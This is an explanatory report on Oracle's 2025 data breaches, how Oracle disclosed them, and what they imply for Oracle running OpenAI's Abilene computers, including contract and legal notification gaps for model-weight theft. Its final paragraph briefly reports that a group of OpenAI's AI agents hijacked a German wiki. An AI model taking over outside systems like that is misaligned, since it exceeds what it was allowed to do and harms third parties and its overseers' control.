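The seller sent a sample of 10,000 lines to Alon Gal, co-founder of the security company Hudson Rock. Gal checked it with customers whose data it appeared to contain, and some confirmed that their data was genuine, Connor Jones reported in The Register. According to FINRA's summary of Hudson Rock's findings, some customers also said the data came from a production environment, meaning a system in real use.

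On March 26, the news site BleepingComputer reported that several companies had confirmed that other samples were genuine, according to Vumetric's *Oracle customers confirm data stolen in alleged cloud breach is valid* (2025). SecurityWeek received similar confirmation from customers. Because several organizations checked separately, real customer records had almost certainly leaked. But the seller had chosen the samples, so the checks don't show how many of the six million records were real or how the seller got them.

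The best public evidence of a break-in was a small text file. The seller created it on an Oracle Cloud login server, according to Iain Thomson of The Register, and gave BleepingComputer the address of a saved copy. Creating a file requires some control over a server, and someone who had only bought old data from another thief would not have that control. The seller also released a several-hour recording that appears to come from an internal Oracle meeting. It suggests wider access to Oracle's systems, but an employee could also have leaked it.

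The copy of the text file saved in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, later disappeared. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont accused Oracle of using the archive's removal process to hide evidence and of overlooking a second copy, according to Security Affairs' *Oracle privately notifies Cloud data breach to customers*. Website owners can ask the archive to remove pages for ordinary reasons, which might include an intruder's message on a login page. But the removal made Oracle's denial harder to check while customers were still trying to verify it.

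### What Oracle told customers in private

On April 1, the security company CybelAngel published the first detailed account of a private admission by Oracle, *Our Investigation of the Oracle Cloud Data Leak*. In it, an unnamed source says Oracle told the people affected that an intruder had been in a shared login service on its Gen 1 servers as early as January 2025, after getting in through a software flaw known for years. By this account, Oracle noticed a possible breach in late February and removed the intruder within days, around the time of the first ransom demand in early March. The intruder had copied email addresses, user names and hashed passwords. Hashing scrambles a password so that nobody can directly reverse it, but a thief can still guess weak passwords and check the guesses.

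A day later, Bloomberg reported that Oracle staff had told some clients about an attacker in a "legacy environment", or old system. Singh (2025) summarized the report for Reuters in *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*. Oracle told these clients that the system had been out of use for eight years, so the stolen credentials posed little risk. It also told some of them that the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike were investigating.

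Both accounts depend on unnamed sources, and CybelAngel had only one. They agree that the system was old and that Oracle had privately admitted a break-in, and Oracle's later letter to customers supports both points. The January and February dates have less support. The seller told BleepingComputer that the breach happened around mid-February, which would fit if the intruder got in during January and copied the data a few weeks later.

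If CybelAngel's source is right that Oracle learned of the intruder in late February, the company had known for three or four weeks when it issued its public denial. Its spokespeople would have chosen their words after the company had investigated the break-in, rather than in reaction to a stranger's claim.

Oracle cloud customers told Beaumont that the company had notified them only verbally, SecurityWeek reported. A verbal notice gives customers little to show their auditors, regulators or insurers. About a week later, Oracle sent its customers an email.

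### The age of the stolen data

Oracle's reassurance depended heavily on the age of the data, because a password from 2017 is much less likely to still work than one from 2024. The available accounts conflict on how old the data was.

| What is dated | Date | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Last use of the system | 2017 | Oracle, speaking privately to customers |
| Newest data, described as at least 16 months old | About December 2023 | CybelAngel's unnamed source |
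| Newest customer credentials | 2024 | Bloomberg's reporting |
| Records the seller gave BleepingComputer | Late 2024 | The seller |
| Records the seller later posted online | 2025 | The seller |

Even the first two dates, which both supposedly come from Oracle, are about six years apart. This could be because customers stopped using the system in 2017 but it kept receiving copies of account records from newer systems. In that case, "not in use" would be narrowly true but quite misleading about the risk.

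The seller might also have mixed in newer data from another theft to raise the price. Techzine reports that customers confirmed samples given to BleepingComputer, but it is unclear whether those samples included the newest records. Bloomberg's 2024 date is harder to dismiss because it apparently came from a person familiar with the incident, not from the seller.

In *Oracle Allegedly claim breached data is from 2017 and earlier*, the security company CYRO compared the 140,000 domains with registration records. It found several domains first registered in 2018 or later, and companies founded as late as 2024 and 2025, which could not have been customers in 2017. This is weaker evidence than dated login records, because a seller can easily pad a list of domains. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it likely that at least some of the data was from 2024.

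### The April letter

Oracle sent its email about 18 days after the data went on sale. In it, Oracle denied "unequivocally" that OCI had suffered a breach, and said that nobody had penetrated an OCI customer's environment, seen or stolen OCI customer data, or interrupted an OCI service. Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach* quotes Oracle's admission: "A hacker did access and publish user names from two obsolete servers". Oracle said that these servers had never been part of OCI, and that the passwords on them were unusable because they were encrypted, hashed or both. It concluded that the hacker could not have reached any customer's environment or data.

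Techzine noted that Oracle did not name the platform the two servers belonged to. CybelAngel's source and Beaumont both pointed to Gen 1, now called Oracle Cloud Classic. They are probably right, since few other Oracle systems would hold login records for so many cloud customers, but Oracle has not publicly confirmed it.

"Obsolete" is also ambiguous. Thomson described Oracle Cloud Classic as still active. Two of its servers could still have been obsolete, but Beaumont also asked why Oracle would then have left them connected to the internet with customers' login records on them, and the answer is unclear. Thomson reported that The Register had asked Oracle for details around a dozen times and received only denials.

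### Beaumont's charge of "wordplay"

In *Oracle attempt to hide serious cybersecurity incident from customers* (2025), Beaumont mainly accuses Oracle of choosing its terms to avoid responsibility. Oracle had renamed its old cloud services "Oracle Classic", so it could truthfully deny a breach of "Oracle Cloud" while knowing about one in Oracle Classic. He called this "part of the wordplay" because the old services were still cloud services that Oracle managed.

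The March denial is the strongest evidence for this charge. Oracle did not mention OCI or Oracle Classic in it, so an ordinary customer would have understood "Oracle Cloud" to mean any Oracle cloud service. The technical evidence also supported that reading. The seller's text file appeared on a server with an oraclecloud.com address, and an analysis published by LevelBlue shows that directory entries in the leaked sample contain the name cloud.oracle.com. Neither name proves that the servers were part of OCI, because an old platform and its replacement can share an internet domain. But customers could hardly have guessed that Oracle did not count a server with an oraclecloud.com address as part of Oracle Cloud.

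Oracle's statement that no Oracle Cloud customers had lost data is hard to defend even by its own definition. A company that used both platforms would be an Oracle Cloud customer, and its records on the old login servers could have been stolen. The list included so many companies that some very likely used both. The statement would be accurate only if Oracle meant that its Oracle Cloud customers had lost no data held on OCI.

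### Oracle's side of the dispute

Oracle may well be right that OCI was not breached, which is the point that matters most to OCI customers. Thomson, who mocked the letter line by line, conceded that "almost no one's saying OCI was breached". CybelAngel's source said that the Gen 1 servers had no connection to the newer Gen 2 platform, though that information may have come from Oracle. Computing criticized Oracle but accepted that its letter was technically true.

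Oracle can also point out that the seller failed to crack the passwords and asked strangers for help, which someone who could log in to thousands of companies' systems would not have needed. If the old and new platforms were separate and the stolen passwords did not work, Oracle's customers on OCI faced little direct danger, and a headline about a breach of "Oracle Cloud" would have alarmed many of them needlessly.

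Companies also have ordinary reasons to say little during an extortion attempt, because public details can help the criminal or interfere with an investigation. Oracle's published policy, *Information Security Incident Response*, commits it to "promptly notify impacted customers" as its contracts and the law require, but not to share suspected incidents or its incident history with anyone else. Private notices followed by a letter are consistent with that policy, though they may not have been prompt. According to CybelAngel, Oracle detected the intruder in late February, and the first known notices came about a month later. Oracle may have told some customers sooner without the press finding out.

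Oracle's argument about passwords doesn't cover keys. The seller also claimed to have key files, and Bloomberg reported that Oracle itself had told customers about stolen "passkeys", according to SecurityWeek. A program can use a stolen key without a cracked password, if the key still works and isn't encrypted. The passages of the letter that journalists published address only user names and passwords. If Oracle knew that the keys were expired or encrypted, saying so would have answered a serious concern.

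### The US government's guidance

On April 16, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised organizations to protect themselves against a possible compromise of "a legacy Oracle cloud environment". CISA (2025) based the guidance on public reporting and described the scope and impact as unconfirmed, so it did not endorse the seller's claims or Oracle's assurance that the risk was small. FINRA had earlier emailed member firms whose domains appeared on the seller's list, but wrote that it could not confirm whether the claims affected any Oracle service.

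CISA was most concerned about credentials written directly into scripts and software, because they are hard to find and a thief may be able to use them for years. The agency told organizations to search their code for them, reset the passwords of affected users, monitor login records for unusual activity, and require a second form of identification that resists phishing. Earlier that month, the FBI had declined to comment on the reported attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

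### Oracle Health and E-Business Suite

The other two incidents involved different systems, and in one of them Oracle was not running the machines.

| Incident | System | Who ran it | What thieves took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle Cloud login records | Two old login servers, probably part of Oracle Cloud Classic | Oracle | User names, email addresses and protected passwords; keys too, according to the seller |
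| Oracle Health | Old servers for moving hospitals' data to newer systems | Oracle Health | Patients' records, including Social Security numbers and test results |
| E-Business Suite | Software that companies use for tasks such as accounting and personnel | Mostly the customers, or hosting companies they hired | Customers' business data, including personal information about employees |

Oracle Health, called Cerner before Oracle bought it, sells electronic medical records systems to hospitals. eDiscovery Today's *Two Data Breaches for Oracle Reported in a Matter of Weeks* (2025) describes a notice, seen by BleepingComputer, in which Oracle Health told affected customers that it had learned of the breach on February 20, 2025. A lawsuit alleges that the intruders used stolen customer credentials to enter Cerner servers that Oracle had not yet moved to its cloud, according to Becker's Hospital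 Review's *Oracle Health sued over alleged data breach affecting US hospitals*. Oracle apparently discovered this breach within days of the one on its login servers, but it told customers that the two were separate. No public evidence links them beyond the timing.

In the E-Business Suite thefts, criminals attacked Oracle's software on systems that customers mostly ran themselves, then emailed executives at many large companies to demand money. On October 2, Oracle's security chief, Rob Duhart, encouraged customers to install its latest updates, and Oracle told employees that the attackers had used known flaws it had fixed in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Investigating Hacks of Customers’ E-Business Suite* (2025). Two days later, Oracle released an emergency fix for a flaw that the July updates had not covered. Arete's *Oracle vulnerability exploited by Cl0p* reports that the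 criminal group Cl0p claimed to have used such a flaw, and that the flaw let attackers run their own programs on a customer's system without logging in.

Oracle's first explanation of the E-Business Suite thefts was incomplete, and customers who had installed every update were still exposed. Early findings in an investigation are often wrong, and Oracle publicly corrected this one within two days. It never gave a comparable public account of the break-in on its login servers.

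### Lawsuits and Oracle's filings

By the end of March 2025, Oracle faced a lawsuit over the alleged cloud breach. The suit sought damages and a promise that Oracle would protect customers' data better, according to Thomas Claburn of The Register. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have publicly ruled in the case and no regulator appears to have published findings on the incident, so Oracle's account of the two servers remains largely untested.

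The Oracle Health cases have gone further. Patients have sued in several states, and at least one court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, has sent its case, *Tripp v. Cerner Corporation*, to the federal court for western Missouri, where the first suit began. In June 2026, Judge Beth Phillips in Missouri let a negligence claim against Oracle Health proceed, according to Rankiteo's *Oracle Health Stuck With Negligence Claim From Data Breach Suit*. She found it plausible that the company had a duty to protect patients' information and failed to do so. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so her ruling does not establish that Oracle Health was negligent.

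Hospitals may also have to pay for the Oracle Health breach. A court has rejected the defense that only the vendor can be liable, according to Paubox's *Judge rules against Oracle Health breach vendor only liability defense*.

Two proposed class actions over the E-Business Suite thefts followed in December 2025. One alleges that Oracle did not deal properly with a July attack until October, allowing more thefts in August and September. It also accuses Oracle and some of its customers of "a strategy of silence" about when the breaches occurred, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Facing Two New Class Actions Over Customer Data Breach* (2025). Oracle's responsibility is harder to establish for these thefts than for breaches of its own servers, because customers control when they install updates, but that defense is weaker for the period before the October fix existed.

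In its annual report for the year to May 2025, a period that includes both the login-server and Oracle Health breaches, Oracle (2025) acknowledged "cybersecurity incidents" but said they had not materially affected its business. It also wrote that attacks "have led" to the compromise of confidential data belonging to Oracle or its customers. It did not name either breach or say how many people were affected.

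"Material" here means important to Oracle's investors. Oracle had $57 billion in revenue that year, so a theft could be a disaster for a hospital and still be immaterial. Oracle has to report cyberattacks to investors only if they are material, so its judgment also meant it did not have to describe the incidents in more detail. A year later, Oracle used the same sentence about the period that includes the E-Business Suite thefts. In that year's accounts, it individually described two lawsuits, one about privacy in the Netherlands and one about what it had told shareholders about its cloud business, and did not mention the 2025 breaches in either description.

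## What the breach disclosures show about Oracle as operator of OpenAI's computers

Oracle runs OpenAI's computers at Abilene, and its 2025 breaches raise questions about whether it can keep intruders out and whether it tells customers promptly and plainly when it fails. The evidence from 2025 is much stronger about disclosure than about prevention.

### Keeping intruders out

The break-in on the old login servers reflects badly on how Oracle maintained them. CybelAngel's unnamed source, as quoted by SecurityWeek, said the intruder got in through a Java flaw from 2020, then installed a web shell (a small program for controlling a server through a web page) and malware aimed at the database of user identities. The HIPAA Journal's *Almost 20 Million Individuals Affected by 2025 Data Breach at Oracle Health/Cerner* (2026) attributes the break-in to a different flaw, CVE-2021-35587, in Oracle's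 own login software. Either flaw would have been at least about three years old by January 2025, so Oracle had plenty of time to fix it.

Oracle's *Corporate Security Practices* (2026) requires each business unit to keep an accurate inventory of its systems, including cloud services. If that rule was already in force in early 2025, someone at Oracle should have known that two "obsolete" servers holding customers' login records were still online.

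Oracle's neglect of one part of an old platform is weak evidence about how well it protects OCI, the newer platform that OpenAI uses. But systems at Abilene could be neglected too, because Oracle has used temporary ones there while moving buildings from construction to operation, and someone has to remember to shut them down.

### Telling customers

The Oracle Health breach has produced a longer record of how Oracle deals with customers after a breach. By August 2025, state filings showed that at least 14,485 people were affected. In October 2026, the reported total reached almost 20 million (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*). Bloomberg attributed that figure to Texas officials, and Oracle Health has not published a total.

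Oracle Health told hospitals about the intrusion within weeks but took much longer to tell them whose records the thief had copied. Baylor Scott & White, a Texas hospital group, heard about the breach in April 2025 and received a list on October 6. AdventHealth's *Oracle Health Data Incident* describes a first notice in March and further information on October 31. Two other hospital groups got their lists only in November, according to The HIPAA Journal.

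Oracle was not responsible for all of the delay. Both AdventHealth and Baylor Scott & White say investigators asked the affected organizations to delay notifying patients, and matching old medical records to people is slow work. But the investigators' request doesn't fully explain why the hospitals had to wait so long for the lists.

The first notices to hospitals reportedly came on paper without a letterhead and told them to phone Oracle Health's security chief rather than email. Customers affected by the login-server breach said Oracle had notified them only verbally.

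Oracle has been more open about flaws in software that customers run themselves. In June 2026 it issued an emergency public warning about a flaw in PeopleSoft, its personnel and finance software (Hale, 2026, *Oracle warns of critical PeopleSoft attack affecting hundreds of customers*). The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and attackers had already used it against more than 100 organizations. Oracle had little choice but to go public, because customers had to protect their own systems. It can fix its own servers without telling anyone, and could do the same after an intrusion into its management systems at Abilene.

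### The argument for concern

The argument that these incidents matter for Stargate has three premises and a modest conclusion:

1. Oracle ran the login servers that the intruder entered.
2. Oracle's public denial covered less than most readers thought it did.
3. The same company, perhaps with the same security staff and disclosure policy, runs OpenAI's computers.
4. OpenAI therefore should not rely on Oracle's word alone about intrusions.

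Oracle's statements support the first two premises. In its April 2025 letter, Oracle did not say that another company ran the two servers. That letter is also the only place where Oracle explained that "Oracle Cloud" meant OCI.

The claim about staff and policy is partly right. Oracle's chief security officer oversees the Integrated Cyber Center, which Oracle says coordinates incident response and "customer trust and security communications matters" across the company. A statement about an intrusion at Abilene would probably go through the center. But each business unit also has its own security team and sets its own technical standards, so the people protecting OCI may be much better at it than those who protected the old login servers.

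Some of Oracle's security leadership has changed. Mary Ann Davidson, its longtime chief security officer, was leaving in August 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle’s Longtime Security Chief Leaves in Reorganization* (2025). Oracle's *Rob Duhart* now lists Duhart, who previously headed the company's cloud security, as chief security officer. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that another executive, Jeppe Larsen, manages its security risks day to day and has overseen cybersecurity matters there since 2023. Both men were at Oracle before the change, though as new leaders they could still bring a new approach to disclosure.

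Oracle also has different incentives with OpenAI. When a breach might affect thousands of customers, a vague public statement can save a company a lot of trouble. At Abilene, Oracle would be dealing with one very large customer whose engineers can ask detailed questions, and misleading that customer would be very risky. But admitting a serious intrusion would also be expensive, so Oracle might be tempted to wait until it was certain.

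Even without the 2025 incidents, nobody guarding something as valuable as model weights should take any supplier's word for its security. But the incidents also suggest what OpenAI should define in its contract with Oracle: which systems count as Oracle's cloud, when a suspected intrusion counts as a breach, and whether notices must be in writing.

### Could an old system lead to a new one?

Oracle's best defense is that the breached servers were never part of OCI. But separate platforms can still be connected through their users and login systems. A customer that moved from one to the other might have kept the same passwords or keys. Both platforms might rely on the same login service. An Oracle employee might have an account on each, so an intruder who stole that person's login could move between them.

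There is no public evidence that any of this happened in 2025. CybelAngel's source said the breach affected the older servers and not the newer ones, but Oracle has not published enough about the incident for outsiders to check this. The published passages of Oracle's April letter do not address employees' accounts or shared login services.

Employee accounts are probably the most important of these at Abilene. OpenAI has almost the whole site to itself, which reduces the risk from other customers, but Oracle's administrators and cloud control plane may serve many sites. Oracle requires approved private connections for remote access to its corporate network and limits access to sensitive information to people who need it. These rules are sensible, but the document summarizes practices across the whole company and doesn't describe who can reach the management network in Texas.

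### Microsoft's record

OpenAI would have faced the same problem had it stayed with Microsoft, its earlier supplier. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials by using a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that they had logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it years earlier, but a flaw in its software let the key work for government and business accounts as well. Oracle's critics worry that something left over from one of its systems could give attackers access to another in the same way.

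The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, concluded in a 2024 report that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticized Microsoft's candor. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a post giving a likely explanation for how the key was stolen. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 2024.

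By that standard, Oracle's conduct in 2025 was poor but not unusual for a large cloud provider. Microsoft clearly did one thing better. Microsoft itself announced the intrusion about four weeks after a customer reported it, while Oracle publicly denied a breach of its cloud and left customers to learn about the login servers privately.

Microsoft has since begun a company-wide security program, tied part of its executives' pay to security and given more customers access to detailed logs. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, two months before Oracle's login records went on sale. No similar body has published an investigation of Oracle, so Microsoft's failures are far better documented, and comparing the two companies' security directly would be unfair to Microsoft.

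The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the 2023 intrusion, using detailed logs that it paid extra for. OpenAI has good reason to want logs that would let it detect intrusions at Abilene without relying on Oracle.

### What OpenAI can ask for

OpenAI's negotiations may have started from Oracle's standard terms. The *Data Processing Agreement* that Oracle (2025) published in August requires it to notify a customer within 24 hours of a "confirmed" breach. The agreement is mainly about personal information, but its breach clause covers all of the customer's content, which would presumably include model weights. Oracle (2023) broadened the clause in January of that year. The earlier terms from Oracle (2019) defined a breach only as one involving personal information, so a theft of weights alone would not have counted.

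The 24-hour promise is weaker than it sounds because the 24 hours begin when Oracle confirms the breach, and the agreement sets no deadline for confirming it. Oracle apparently took about a month to tell customers about the breach of its login servers, and the promise would not necessarily have shortened that delay.

The definition of a breach leaves another gap because it covers only unauthorized access to the customer's content or other harm to that content. If an intruder spent weeks mapping Abilene's management network without opening any OpenAI files, Oracle could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, even though OpenAI would want to know.

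The agreement also lets customers audit Oracle once a year, which can include inspecting the data center. They must send Oracle a plan two weeks ahead, come during business hours and agree with Oracle on any outside auditor. If an independent auditor has tested the same controls in the past year and Oracle confirms that nothing important has changed, the customer must accept that auditor's report instead. An announced visit could reveal a badly designed system but would be less likely to catch a technician who routinely breaks the rules.

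OpenAI is in a strong position to get better terms, such as notice of suspected intrusions, copies of Oracle's security logs, unannounced inspections and a role in any investigation. It may already have these terms, but its contract with Oracle is not public.

OpenAI's own monitoring would help even without Oracle's cooperation. OpenAI can watch its operating systems, software and the traffic its servers send. It can't see inside the cloud control plane or, as far as is known, all of the management network. For those systems it depends on what Oracle records and chooses to share.

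### What the law requires

Most disclosure laws protect investors or people whose personal information has leaked. Very few cover the theft of an AI model, and these apply to the model's developer.

| Rule | What triggers it | Oracle | OpenAI | Building owners and landowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | An incident that a public company judges material | Yes | Only if its shares are publicly traded | Only if their shares are publicly traded |
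| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | A breach of patients' records | When it handles records for hospitals | Only if it handles such records for a health care provider | No |
| State breach-notice laws | Theft of certain personal information | Generally has to tell the customer that owns the data | Generally has to tell the people affected | Only for data they hold |
| California's frontier AI law | Theft of weights that results in death or injury, among other incidents | No | Yes | No |
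| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models on the EU market | No | Yes | No |

Under the US securities rule, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. Oracle judged its 2025 incidents immaterial. A theft of OpenAI's weights from Abilene would be harder to call immaterial, because losing OpenAI's business would be a disaster for Oracle's investors. But Oracle would still be the first to decide whether an incident was material, and it might well decide that an intrusion that exposed no weights was not.

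A company can also voluntarily report an incident before deciding whether it is material. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings, gives the example of Upbound Group, which in 2026 voluntarily reported incidents it considered immaterial. Oracle could have reported voluntarily in 2025.

The securities rule could become weaker. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, has received a petition to rescind it, and the agency's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects the responses. Companies were still filing under the rule in June 2026. Thomson Reuters reported that the SEC planned to propose wider changes to its disclosure rules in the fall, and that its chairman wanted companies to focus on information important to investors.

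Breach-notice laws require notice in two steps. Under HIPAA, a vendor has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital, which then has up to 60 days to tell patients. Consistent with this, Oracle Health told hospitals that they were responsible for notifying patients. Theft of stored ChatGPT conversations might trigger these laws, but theft of model weights from the same servers would not, because weights are not personal information in the ordinary sense.

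California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. As enacted, unauthorized access to weights qualifies only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A foreign government could therefore copy OpenAI's best model and use it secretly for years without triggering that provision.

The EU comes closer to covering the theft itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the act's voluntary code of practice, which calls for a first report within five days of learning of a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights. Regulators receive the report but don't have to publish it.

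### An intruder in the management network

Suppose someone steals an Oracle technician's login and uses it to enter the management network at Abilene. Over two weeks, the intruder restarts several servers, alters the firmware on one, and copies part of a model that OpenAI sells in Europe.

Oracle's security team might be the first to notice a problem, if it saw the technician's account being used at odd hours. OpenAI might instead notice the restarts first and ask about them, but servers often restart for repairs. Oracle could reply in good faith that its records showed routine maintenance by an authorized technician, so OpenAI would do better to ask for the logs and check whether the repairs had taken place.

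| Who would learn of it | When | Under what duty |
|---|---|---|
| OCI's security team | When someone spots the unusual activity, possibly weeks later | Oracle's own policies |
| Oracle's central security unit | Once the team reports the incident | Oracle's own policies |
| OpenAI | Within 24 hours of confirmation under Oracle's standard terms; perhaps sooner | Its contract with Oracle, which may differ |
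| EU regulators | Within five days of OpenAI learning of the theft | The AI Act and its code of practice |
| Investors and the public | Four business days after Oracle decides the incident is material, if it does | US securities rule |
| Crusoe and Lancium | When Oracle needs their help, for example to check door records | No known duty |

The longest delay would probably come before Oracle confirmed the breach. Oracle warns investors that it may not detect or confirm an intrusion for "a significant period of time". OpenAI could use early notice to move its training jobs, replace its encryption keys and cut off outgoing traffic. By the time a confirmed report arrived, the intruder might have finished copying the model weights.

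The FBI might also ask the companies to keep a breach quiet while it investigated. In the Oracle Health case, hospitals learned of the breach while investigators were asking them to delay telling patients. A similar request about a breach at Abilene could delay a public announcement without stopping Oracle from telling OpenAI.

If the intruder did not touch any weights, most of these duties would not apply. Oracle's standard terms might not require it to notify OpenAI, the EU would probably receive no report, and Oracle would tell investors only if it considered the incident material for some other reason.

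OpenAI would be even less likely to be told if the intruder broke into a system that Crusoe or Lancium ran, such as cooling or power controls, because neither company has a known contract with OpenAI. Oracle's standard agreement requires it to impose equal security terms on subcontractors that handle customers' personal information, but that wouldn't normally include a company that only maintains chillers, so OpenAI might first learn of the intrusion when its servers overheated.

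### OpenAI's silence

OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on Oracle's 2025 breaches or said whether it asked Oracle for any assurances. It agreed to rent another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle in July 2025, three months after the letter about the two obsolete servers. Oracle may have reassured OpenAI privately, or OpenAI may have decided it needed the computers badly enough to accept the risk.

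OpenAI has not always disclosed incidents promptly, so its silence is hard to interpret. In 2023 an intruder stole details of its technology from an internal discussion forum, and OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public (ITPro, *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, 2024). In 2026 it confirmed that a group of its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki, but only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). Even if Oracle told OpenAI promptly about an intrusion at Abilene, the public might not hear about it from either company.
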